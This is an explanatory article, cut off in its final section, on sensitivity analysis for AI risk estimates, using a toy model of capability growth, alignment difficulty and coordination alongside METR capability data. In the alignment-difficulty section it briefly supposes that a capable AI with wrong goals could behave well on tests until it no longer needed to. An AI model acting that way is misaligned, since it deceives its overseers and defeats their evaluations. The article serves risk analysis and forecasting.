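# Sensitivity analysis for AI risk estimates: which assumptions change the conclusion

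## What does a sensitivity analysis of an AI risk estimate test?

An AI risk estimate is an estimate of how likely advanced artificial intelligence is to cause a specified harm, up to human extinction, within a given period. People use these estimates to decide whether to require a safeguard, slow development down or spend more on safety research. Nobody can measure the frequency of an event that has never happened, so every estimate rests on assumptions. These are usually about how fast AI capabilities will grow, how hard it is to make an advanced system pursue the goals its developers intend (alignment difficulty), and whether rival developers will agree to hold back. A sensitivity analysis varies these assumptions to test how much the estimate moves and whether the conclusion changes.

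A sensitivity analysis needs a model, meaning a rule that turns assumptions into a result. *Why Model?* (Epstein, 2008) argues that anyone who makes a projection, even one who offers only a number, is using a model, usually an implicit one whose assumptions are hidden and whose consistency is untested. Writing the model down lets other people change an assumption and rerun it, which Epstein says they cannot do with an implicit model.

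The dataset for *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) records, for each AI system questioned, an estimate, a pair of bounds and the causes the system named over five runs. A reader can compare the systems but cannot work out from these answers how an estimate would change if one of the causes were removed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a single extinction probability can still be informative when its time horizon, deployment assumptions, evidence and endpoint are clear. Otherwise, two people who quote 2 percent and 20 percent may differ only because they have different periods in mind, or because one assumes safeguards that the other leaves out.

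### An example model

A small model shows the parts. Suppose a government wants the probability P that AI causes a catastrophe in some period, and writes

P = D × M × (1 − 0.6C).

The last factor is the share of the risk that remains, averaged over two cases. With probability C, developers coordinate on a slowdown, which leaves 40 percent of the risk. With probability 1 − C, they do not, and all of it remains. The average is 0.4C + (1 − C), or 1 − 0.6C.

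| Parameter | Low | Central | High | End that raises risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D: chance that someone builds dangerous AI in the period (capability growth) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 | High |
| M: chance that it escapes control if nobody slows down (alignment difficulty) | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.6 | High |
| C: chance of a coordinated slowdown | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Low |

These numbers are invented, so the result is not an estimate of real risk. At the central values, the result is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.82 = 0.1312, or 13.1 percent.

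That figure can support a recommendation only when it is tied to a decision. Suppose a safeguard would remove the whole risk but impose a certain loss equal to 7 percent of L, the harm a catastrophe would do. Without the safeguard, the expected loss is P × L, so the government should adopt it when P exceeds 7 percent. L cancels only because the safeguard's loss is a fraction of L. If the safeguard had a dollar cost instead, the comparison would also require a value for L. That value would be contentious because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes, quantifying existential loss requires explicit choices about consequences and values.

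The example has inputs (D, M and C), an output (13.1 percent) and a conclusion (the risk is above 7 percent, so adopt the safeguard). The 60 percent, the 7 percent and the decision to multiply the factors are also assumptions, and an analyst could vary any of them.

### The output can move while the conclusion stands

Raising M from 0.2 to 0.6 triples P to 39.4 percent but doesn't change the advice. If M is kept at 0.2 and the safeguard costs 13 percent of the harm instead of 7, the central estimate of P exceeds the threshold by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Lowering D from 0.8 to 0.79, a change too small to argue about, then reduces P to 12.96 percent and reverses the decision.

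The threshold therefore determines which inputs can change the decision. If each parameter moves alone across its range, only M can reverse the decision at a threshold of 7 percent. At 10 percent, D can also reverse it, because its low value brings P down to 8.2 percent. At 12 percent all three can, and at 3 percent none can. The four cases assume the same beliefs about AI and differ only in the price of the safeguard.

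Agricultural economists have long worked with this distinction. Pannell (1997), in *Sensitivity analysis of normative economic models*, defines sensitivity analysis as the investigation of possible changes and errors in a model's assumptions and their effects on its conclusions. Many of Pannell's examples come from MIDAS, a model that calculates the most profitable mix of crops and livestock for farms in a region of Western Australia. On one type of soil, the best use of the land is pasture for sheep. Crops would do as well there only if the price of wheat rose by 50 percent, the price of wool fell by 80 percent, or the price of lupins rose by 130 percent. Each of these thresholds is a switching value, the point at which changing one parameter changes the conclusion while the others stay fixed. A farmer who knows these values can judge whether the wool price could fall by 80 percent without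 having to forecast it.

Pannell also looks at how much a wrong decision would lose. The most profitable plan in MIDAS puts 60 percent of the farm under crops, but any share between 40 and 70 percent comes within $5,000 of the maximum profit. A conclusion can therefore be fragile even when acting on the wrong one makes little difference. In the example model, if P were really 6.9 percent, the rule would be to reject the safeguard, but a government that adopted it anyway would lose the equivalent of only 0.1 percent of the harm at stake.

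*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models AI agents that weigh profit against a proxy reward, a stand-in goal that can draw them away from profit. In an exploratory exercise, the researchers asked language models for plausible answers and worked back to the parameters, partly to test whether a second equilibrium, with much more diversion towards the proxy reward, could coexist with the reported outcome. The resulting parameters all implied a single equilibrium, but the probability of a common loss was about 68 percent in one case and 83 percent in another. That gap would matter to an insurer, though not to someone who only wants to know whether a second equilibrium exists. The calculations also depend on assumptions the researchers did not ask about, such as the scale of the reward, so the single-equilibrium finding holds for the parameters they tried but could fail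 for others.

### Uncertainty analysis and sensitivity analysis

Specialists distinguish uncertainty analysis from sensitivity analysis, though everyday usage conflates them. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) defines uncertainty analysis as measuring how uncertain a prediction is, and sensitivity analysis as identifying which inputs are responsible for that uncertainty. Uncertainty analysis ideally comes first, because an analyst has to measure the spread of results before dividing it among the inputs. In practice, the analyst runs the model many times with inputs from across their plausible ranges, examines the distribution of results, and then apportions its variance among the inputs.

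A common measure of an input's share is the first-order sensitivity index,

S = Var(E[P | X]) / Var(P),

where X is the input in question. To compute it, hold X at one value and average the output over all the other inputs; repeat for each value of X; then divide the variance of those averages by the total variance of the output. The index equals the fraction by which the variance would fall, on average, if someone could learn the true value of X. In the example model, uncertainty analysis gives a range for P from 1.6 to 53.6 percent. Sensitivity analysis attributes about 82 percent of the variance to M alone, if the three values of each parameter are equally likely and independent of one another.

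The index does not depend on the decision. M's share of the variance is 82 percent whether the safeguard costs 3 percent of the harm or 12 percent, but no parameter can reverse the decision on its own at 3 percent, and three can at 12 percent. Variance shares are needed to improve the forecast, but a regulator choosing whether to act needs to know which assumptions could move the result across the threshold.

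*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked variables where the probability of each depends on the ones that feed into it. The analyst varies the probabilities of the root variables, which nothing else feeds into, and observes which changes affect the final risk thresholds most. The analyst can then set tolerance levels for the inputs, so that a regulator has intermediate limits to monitor as well as a final red line.

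Economists often use "sensitivity analysis" to mean checking how robust a prediction is, which Saltelli and colleagues would call uncertainty analysis. Saltelli's group suspects that this usage goes back to an influential paper by the econometrician Edward Leamer. Pannell's definition covers both kinds of analysis, along with the test of the conclusion.

### Origins, and Leamer's argument

Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues (2024), in *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis*, suggest that the field began in 1905, when the statistician Karl Pearson proposed the correlation ratio, which is the same quantity as the first-order index above. Ronald Fisher developed the design of experiments in the 1920s and 1930s, and military planners took up the methods during the Second World War. Until the 1980s most analysts worked by hand on models with a few inputs. Cheaper computers then let them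 draw inputs at random and run large models repeatedly. In 1993 the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol' published a general way to split the variance of an output among inputs and their interactions.

Leamer (1983), in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, complained that economists fit perhaps thousands of statistical models to the same data and publish the one or two they find pleasing. Readers know this and discount the results. Tables that show an estimate with a few variables added or dropped help a little, but they cover a very small part of the possible assumptions. Leamer wanted researchers to report which whole sets of assumptions lead to the same inference and which reverse it, and summarized this as "The mapping is the message." An inference that minor changes in assumptions can reverse is fragile, and nobody should believe it.

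Leamer's example was capital punishment. A regression of the murder rate on every available variable, using 1950 data from 44 American states, implies that each execution prevents about 13 murders, with a standard error of about 7. Leamer then imagined five researchers who disagree about which variables belong in the equation. Each keeps the variables they consider important and may combine the doubtful ones in any linear way. The table gives the lowest and highest estimates each could reach for the change in murders per execution.

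| Researcher | Variables considered important | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right winger | Punishment | −22.56 | −0.86 |
| Rational maximizer | Punishment and economic conditions | −15.91 | −10.24 |
| Eye-for-an-eye | Probability of execution | −28.66 | 1.91 |
| Bleeding heart | Economic conditions | −25.59 | 12.37 |
| Crime of passion | Economic and social conditions | −17.32 | 4.10 |

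The right winger's estimate varies by a factor of 26 but never changes sign, so executions deter murder in every equation that this researcher would accept. Each of the last three researchers can find an equation in which executions lead to more murders. Leamer judged any inference about deterrence from these data too fragile to believe, even without allowing for the possibility that states with many murders adopt the death penalty because of them.

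Other econometricians criticized the technique. *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?* shows that the extreme bounds are functions of a standard test statistic for dropping variables, so they contain no information that traditional methods lack. It adds that the choice of doubtful variables is as arbitrary as the selective reporting Leamer attacked. The first objection is specific to regression, but the second also applies to AI risk models, because someone always has to choose what to vary and how far.

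Angrist and Pischke (2010) say sensitivity analysis had a "salutary but not a revolutionary" effect on economics, and credit the later gains in credibility to better research designs, built on real or natural experiments. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no past catastrophes to compare, so they depend more on showing how their assumptions lead to their results.

Varying the assumptions behind an estimate can be uncomfortable. In the dispute over the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, Quiggin (2006), in *Sensitivity analysis*, pointed out that varying the parameters soon exposes the crucial one, the pure rate of time preference. This is the rate at which future costs and benefits are discounted merely because they lie in the future. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012) cites criticism of both the review and its opponents for lacking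 a rigorous analysis, and quotes Leamer's later explanation of why thorough methods are rare: "their honesty seems destructive". Letting every input vary over its full range may produce a result that runs from large losses to large gains, which clients seldom want. Saltelli and colleagues warn that modellers may then adjust the input ranges until the output looks more presentable.

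## Where do the low, central and high values come from?

Readers can rarely check where a model's input ranges came from, yet the ranges affect which input looks important. In the example model, D and M enter the formula in the same way, so a 10 percent rise in either one raises P by 10 percent. M accounts for 82 percent of the variance and D for only 8 percent because M has the wider range. M's highest value is 12 times its lowest, while D's is less than twice its lowest. If the analyst gave M a range of 0.15 to 0.25 instead, M's share would fall to 31 percent and D's would rise to 47 percent. A carelessly chosen range can therefore lead researchers to study the wrong input if it is too wide, or to overlook the right one if it is too narrow.

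### What "low" and "high" mean

"Smallest plausible value" is too vague without a probability attached. One expert may take it to mean a value that would be a mild surprise, another a value that is barely possible. If a quantity has a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the range from the 1st to the 99th percentile is about three and a half times as wide as the range from the 25th to the 75th, so two experts with identical beliefs can give ranges that differ by that factor. The usual remedy is to choose the percentiles in advance and use the same ones for every parameter. For example, the low, central and high values could be the 10th percentile, the median and the 90th percentile. The expert then believes there is a 10 percent chance that the true value is below the low value and a 10 percent chance that it is above the high one.

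Parameters that are themselves probabilities need more care. A person asked to estimate the chance of a coordinated slowdown could reasonably give a single number. Low and high values around it might describe how much informed people disagree, or how far one person would expect their own estimate to move after learning more. These two ranges can differ a lot, so the analyst has to say which one they mean.

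The values can come from measured trends, expert surveys, the spread between published models, or the analyst's own judgment. Survey answers depend heavily on wording. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would reach human level. The median answer was 2047 when the question defined this as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 when the question was about the full automation of every occupation. An occupation is largely a bundle of tasks, so the second date ought to follow fairly soon after the first, and most of the 69-year gap probably reflects the question. The researchers also gave very different answers depending on whether they were given a year and asked for a probability, or given a probability and asked for a year. An analyst who uses only one version of the question leaves out an uncertainty larger than many published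 ranges.

Surveys inside AI companies have similar problems. METR, a Berkeley research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed a February 2026 risk report from the AI developer Anthropic. METR (2026) concluded that the report's survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It cited the sample size, the framing, and METR's own earlier difficulty in getting calibrated answers to such questions.

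The spread between published models understates the uncertainty when the models share data. Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that several famous forecasts of rapid AI progress build on a single data set, METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. If those measurements are misleading, all the forecasts err in the same direction.

### Capability growth

METR's measure is the time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it with 170 tasks, mostly in software. Skilled people attempted the tasks, and the researchers recorded how long the successful ones took. AI agents then attempted the same tasks. For each agent, the researchers fitted a curve of the form

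p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. The horizon at 80 percent success was about five times shorter, which matters to anyone who needs reliable work.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a horizon of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT), 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The 2025 paper found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or grew by a factor of 3.3 a year. In January 2026 METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists as the current version. Since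 2023, the horizon has doubled every 131 days on the new tasks and every 165 days on the old ones, which is 6.9-fold and 4.6-fold growth a year. This difference comes largely from the choice of tasks, because the two trends use mostly the same AI models.

Measurements of individual frontier models are much less certain than the trend. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from about 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Its predecessor, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about 5 hours. The 12-hour estimate therefore implies that the horizon was doubling every two months, while the bottom of the interval implies hardly any growth and the top implies a doubling every three weeks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and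 colleagues, 2026) reported in November that capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

The benchmark tasks may also not represent real research work. In the 2025 paper, AI agents did much worse on less structured, "messier" tasks, and Naam argues that horizons on real research work are far shorter than on the benchmark and are growing more slowly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports the claim that they are shorter. In October 2026 the company's agents succeeded on 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their 50 percent horizon on this work was a few hours at most. The evidence on growth is less favourable to Naam. The agents' success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks was 35 percent in October, up from 23 percent in March on tasks half as long, so the horizon at that level of success more than doubled in seven months.

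In November 2026 METR published two analyses of whether progress had sped up. For one, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff examined the company's internal data and interviewed its researchers. The blogger thezvi quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

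That interval covers only statistical error. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Outsiders cannot fully check the headline figure because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

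The second analysis concerns pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for its models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve science problems.

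The size of the speed-up varies by measure. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the index, found faster growth after the first "reasoning" models arrived in September 2024, but found no acceleration in one of four metrics, the one based on a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2.

| Measure | Rates compared | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| WeirdML V2 (Epoch AI) | One trend fits the whole period | 1 |
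| Index growth, all developers (Bot Mutiny, citing METR) | Since October 2025 against before | 1.4 |
| Time horizon (METR) | Doubling in 131 days against seven months | 1.6 |
| Index growth, Anthropic only (thezvi, quoting METR) | Since October 2025 against before | 1.9 |
| Index growth at the frontier (Epoch AI) | 14 points a year for reasoning models against 6 for others | 2.3 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss (Cotra and Denain) | 0.156 a year against 0.022 | 7.1 |

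These ratios compare different periods and units, and gaining twice as many index points a year does not necessarily mean gaining twice as much capability. Even so, they show that a range taken from one metric is too narrow.

Many ranges set in 2025 no longer contain the current rate. In the 2025 paper, growth since 2023 matched the longer trend to within 11 percent. An analyst who allowed 11 percent either side of a seven-month doubling time would have had a range of roughly 190 to 240 days, which excludes both 165 and 131 days. A more cautious analyst, who allowed for growth at half to twice the old rate, would have included both. Even then, METR's central estimate for Anthropic would be at the very top of the range, and the change in OpenAI's loss would be far outside it.

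How to redraw the range depends on why progress sped up. METR attributes most of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI doing research, and says it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If that is right, better models will speed up work on their successors, and the high value should be well above today's rate. The writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, and then held steady. Anthropic's rate did the same a year later, so Anthropic may have made the same one-time shift late. In that case the central value should rise, but there is less reason to raise the high value.

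The loss data are open to a similar dispute. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. The figures in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* fit this account. Loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, a drop that would take more than three and a half years at 0.022 a year. Most of the progress before 2026 therefore seems to have come at the start, and the long near-standstill that followed makes the later slope look steeper. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI credits the change mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation.

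### Alignment difficulty

Alignment difficulty has no agreed unit and no trend comparable to the time horizon. The example model expresses it as a probability, M, which is easy to multiply but mixes the difficulty of the problem with the time and effort available to solve it. Two people who agree about the technical problem can still give different values of M if only one of them expects a race.

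How long alignment might take is a more concrete proxy. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, says he thinks it will take more than a few months and probably more than a year. He thinks even a decade would probably be too short if only humans did the research, but a few years might be enough with a very large workforce of trustworthy AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed.

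An estimate in years can be turned into a probability of failure. If T is the time alignment needs and A is the time available before AI becomes dangerous, then

M = P(T > A).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment has a 50 percent chance of taking more than one year and a 20 percent chance of taking more than ten. Developers who have one year face an M of 0.5. A slowdown that gives them ten years reduces M to 0.2, which leaves 40 percent of the risk, the same share that the example model assumes. In the formula, M also depends on the other two parameters, because capability growth and coordination both affect A. If an expert already assumes a slowdown when estimating M, the model will count the slowdown twice.

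Difficulty can also be expressed as a safety tax, the extra money, compute or time a safe system needs compared with an unsafe one. Developers can budget for this tax, and part of it can be expressed as delay. For example, a company that diverts a fifth of a fixed compute supply to safety needs 25 percent longer for the same training run. But using a safety tax assumes that someone knows which safety measures would work. Some models use the productivity of safety research instead, which has the same weakness.

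These proxies all give an analyst little to calibrate against because, according to Kokotajlo, the worst failures may stay hidden. A capable system with the wrong goals could behave well until it no longer needed to, so success on today's tests is weak evidence about the upper end of M. A wide range for M is therefore justified. M's large share of the variance in the example model would fairly reflect how little is known about it, as long as the analyst has defined the ends of the other ranges in the same way.

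### Coordination

Kokotajlo's group has published an estimate for coordination. The group describes an agreement called Plan A, in which the United States and China ban rapid, AI-driven leaps in AI research, make their research transparent and delay superintelligence until about 2040. It puts the chance that this or something like it happens at 5 to 20 percent. Even with Plan A in place, Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe.

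If the range for C in the example model is 5 to 20 percent instead of 10 to 60 percent, P varies only from 15.5 to 14.1 percent, rather than from 15.0 to 10.2 percent. Coordination then looks much less important, even though an actual agreement would have the same effect. C is also broader than Plan A because it includes deals between companies and less ambitious deals between governments, so its probability should be at least as high.

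Historical cases can provide evidence for such a number. In Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo discusses two, the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. In the first, a leading power restrained itself to get a deal. In the second, hostile governments coordinated constantly while one spied on the other's atomic bomb project. Kokotajlo also notes that a country's own AI could turn on it, while its nuclear weapons are very unlikely to, which favours agreement on AI. The two cases show that rivals can cooperate, but they are too few to give a frequency, and both are successes. Estimating a frequency would require a list of all comparable attempts, including those where talks failed or a party cheated.

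Another approach is to split the event into steps. Both governments must want a deal, they must agree on terms, and they must keep to them. With a 40 percent chance at each step, given that the earlier steps have succeeded, the overall chance is 6.4 percent. With 60 percent at each step, it is 21.6 percent. Fairly ordinary disagreement about the steps can therefore produce a range as wide as the authors'. Splitting the event is useful because different evidence applies to each step. Kokotajlo's group estimates that about 99 percent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare and inspect. That estimate helps in judging whether a deal would hold, but is little help in judging whether either government will want one. OpenAI's recent proposal for common limits between developers, and Kaplan's offer to collaborate on shared measures, are evidence that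 some companies are willing to cooperate, though neither commits a government to anything.

### Overconfident ranges and correlated experts

People tend to make ranges too narrow when they rely on judgment. A range from the 10th to the 90th percentile should miss the truth one time in five; if an expert's ranges miss half the time, the expert is overconfident. In January 2026, for example, Cotra forecast METR's longest 50 percent time horizon at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours and a range from 15 hours (20th percentile) to 40 hours (80th). By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, already considered the forecast much too conservative. A single miss would be weak evidence of overconfidence, since a range between those percentiles should miss four times in ten. Repeated misses in the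 same direction are stronger evidence, and Cotra acknowledges an earlier one in the title. An analyst with a record of past forecasts can count the misses and widen new ranges to match.

Asking more experts helps less than it seems to, because they read the same papers and talk to each other. If n experts have equally large errors, and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

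n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. Twenty experts with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.9 independent ones, and no number of additional experts could bring that to more than 2. The acceleration at Anthropic may be a case of such shared error. thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected one of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In thezvi's view, public models alone could support a story of mostly unchanged progress, and only the unreleased models ruled it out. nostalgebraist disputes this and sees the change in the public data as well.

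Averaging the ends of experts' ranges can hide their disagreement. If one expert puts M between 0.05 and 0.1 and another puts it between 0.4 and 0.6, the averages give a range of 0.225 to 0.35, which contains no value that either expert considers likely. It is better to take percentiles from a mixture of the two distributions, or to run the model once for each expert.

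## How are assumptions varied, one at a time and together?

Once every parameter has a low, central and high value, an analyst can vary the parameters separately or together. In one-way analysis, the analyst sets one parameter to its low value and then its high value while keeping the others at their central values. This takes seven calculations for the example model: one with every parameter at its central value, and two each for D (the chance that someone builds dangerous AI), M (the chance that it escapes control if nobody slows down) and C (the chance of a coordinated slowdown).

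| Parameter | P at its low value | P at its high value | Distance between them | End that raises risk | Crosses 7 percent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 3.3% | 39.4% | 36.1 points | High | Yes |
| D | 8.2% | 15.6% | 7.4 points | High | No |
| C | 15.0% | 10.2% | 4.8 points | Low | No |

From the central result of 13.1 percent, only M can bring P below the 7 percent threshold.

Analysts often draw such a table as a tornado diagram. Each parameter gets a horizontal bar from its lowest result to its highest, and a vertical line marks the central result. The bars are stacked with the longest at the top, which gives the diagram its tornado shape. M's bar would extend 26 points to the right of the central line and 10 to the left. A second vertical line at 7 percent would cross M's bar and miss the other two. Without that line, the diagram does not show whether any parameter changes the conclusion.

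*Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (Kozlova and Yeomans, 2026) points out that a tornado diagram cannot detect a curved relationship, because it uses only two values per input. If risk were highest at a middling speed of AI progress and equally low at either extreme, the bar for speed would have no length. A spider diagram avoids this by plotting the output at several values of each input, with one line per input. Its horizontal axis is the percentage change in the input, so all inputs have to change by the same percentages, which is rarely realistic. In the example model, a 25 percent rise takes D to 1, the maximum for a probability, while M could triple.

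### Switching values

Setting P to 0.07 and solving for one parameter at a time gives the switching values:

M = 0.07 / (0.8 × 0.82) = 0.107

D = 0.07 / (0.2 × 0.82) = 0.43

C = (1 − 0.07 / (0.8 × 0.2)) / 0.6 = 0.94.

M's switching value is within its plausible range of 0.05 to 0.6. D's is below its lowest plausible value, 0.5, and C's is far above its highest, 0.6.

*Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), HM Treasury's guidance for British civil servants, applies the same algebra to an imaginary project with an initial cost of £2 million. The project's benefits over five years are worth £3.54 million in today's money and its other costs come to £0.96 million, so it stays worthwhile until the initial cost reaches £2.58 million, an overrun of 29 percent. If a model is too complicated to rearrange, the guidance allows analysts to change the number in the spreadsheet by trial and error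 until the net benefit reaches zero. If each run halves the range being searched, ten runs locate the value to within a thousandth of the original range.

Switching values are useful when people disagree about ranges, because D's switching value does not depend on the range anyone gave D. A reader who thinks D could be as low as 0.4 can see, without asking the analyst to rerun anything, that the conclusion would not hold at that value. D's switching value does depend on the central values of M and C.

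### What one-way analysis misses

Suppose D is 0.5 and C is 0.6, both within their ranges. Then P = 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.64, or 6.4 percent, and the government should reject the safeguard. Neither change alone leads to rejection, so someone who read only the one-way table would conclude that D and C could not affect the decision.

Adding up the one-way effects understates the worst case. Starting from 13.1 percent, the three separate moves towards higher risk add 26.2, 2.5 and 1.9 points, for a total of 43.7 percent, but making all three moves together gives 53.6 percent. The model multiplies its inputs, so an increase in D adds more risk when M is already high.

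Varying one input at a time misses more of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. Saltelli and Annoni (2010) argue this geometrically in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*. With three inputs, the possible combinations form a cube, with the central values in the middle. Moving one input at a time from the middle reaches the centres of the faces but never the corners, so every point tested lies within the sphere that just fits inside the cube. That sphere fills about half of the cube, but with ten inputs the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25 percent of the space. One-way analysis explores only part of that sphere, because it moves only along the axes.

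Much of the input space may be unimportant, though. If nine of the ten inputs hardly affected the output, an analyst could ignore nearly all of that space and lose little. One-way analysis is also accurate for a model that simply adds up its inputs. But an analyst who has varied the inputs only one at a time can't tell whether the model behaves that way.

### Every combination on a grid

An analyst can calculate P for all 27 combinations of three inputs at three values each. The table gives the results in percent. Risk rises with M and D and falls with C.

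| M | D | C = 0.1 | C = 0.3 | C = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 9.4 | 8.2 | 6.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 15.0 | 13.1 | 10.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 12.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 28.2 | 24.6 | 19.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 45.1 | 39.4 | 30.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 53.6 | 46.7 | 36.5 |

P exceeds 7 percent in 17 of the 27 cells: none of the nine with low M, eight of the nine with central M and all nine with high M. D and C therefore affect the decision only when M is near its central value, so people who agree that M is 0.6, or that it is 0.05, can agree about the safeguard even if they disagree about everything else in the model. The one-way analysis covered seven of the 27 cells, and P was above the threshold in six of them, which made the case for the safeguard look stronger than it is.

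The grid also shows that M has no single switching value. The general formula is

M = 0.07 / (D × (1 − 0.6C)),

which gives 0.078 when D and C take their most dangerous values and 0.219 when they take their safest. The 0.107 from the one-way analysis is one point on this boundary. Someone whose estimate of M is above 0.219 should favour the safeguard whatever they believe about D and C within their ranges, and someone below 0.078 should oppose it.

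Full grids soon become too large, since ten inputs at three values each give 59,049 combinations. A common compromise is to vary two inputs at a time and show the results as a table or a heat map. But ten inputs make 45 pairs, and this method misses any effect that appears only when three inputs change together. Another compromise is to write a few scenarios, such as "fast progress, hard alignment, no agreement", and run the model for each. Kozlova and Yeomans object that a reader cannot then tell which input caused the difference between two scenarios.

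### Monte Carlo simulation

Monte Carlo simulation replaces the grid with random draws. The analyst gives each input a probability distribution, draws one value from each, calculates the output and repeats this thousands of times. The results show the average output, its range and the share of draws above a threshold. Their precision depends on the number of draws, not directly on the number of inputs. With 1,000 draws, a share near 63 percent has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, and halving that error takes four times as many draws. Quasi-random sampling chooses each new point based on the earlier ones, so it covers the space more evenly and usually needs fewer points for the same precision.

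Random sampling requires assuming a distribution for the inputs, which a grid doesn't. If the three values of each input are equally likely and the inputs are independent, the share of draws above 7 percent approaches 17/27, or 63 percent, and P averages 17 percent. If each central value is instead twice as likely as either extreme, the share rises to 72 percent and the average falls to 16.1 percent. The share of grid cells above 7 percent is therefore a probability only if one considers all the cells equally likely.

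The decision about the safeguard should compare the average P with the 7 percent threshold, because the expected loss is proportional to P. The 10 cells below the threshold are the cases in which the safeguard would turn out not to have been worth its cost. The average is higher than the central estimate of 13.1 percent because M's high value, at three times its central value, raises the average more than its low value reduces it. An analyst who puts best guesses into a model like this one and reports the result will usually understate the average risk.

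A conclusion that follows from the central estimates can become uncertain once the uncertainty in those estimates is included. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with no growth in computing hardware or human research staff. In the model, this requires two rates of return to exceed 1. One measures how fast AI becomes able to do more research tasks, and the other how fast it gets more research out of each unit of computing power. At the point estimates of 3.45 and 1.07, the explosion happens. But the 95 percent interval for the second rate runs from 0.45 to 2.52, and in the Monte Carlo simulation the explosion happens in only 49 percent of draws.

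### Sobol indices

Kozlova and Yeomans use the term "global sensitivity analysis" for an analysis that covers the whole input space. They count a Monte Carlo simulation as one only if the researchers also analyse how the sampled inputs relate to the output. The most common way to do this is with Sobol indices, which include the first-order index.

M's first-order index can be calculated from the grid. Averaged over all the values of D and C, P is 3 percent when M is low, 12 percent when M is central and 36 percent when M is high. The variance of these three averages is 194 squared percentage points, and the variance across all 27 cells is 236. The index is the ratio of the two, 82 percent.

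The total index of an input X adds every interaction in which X takes part:

T = E[Var(P | all inputs except X)] / Var(P).

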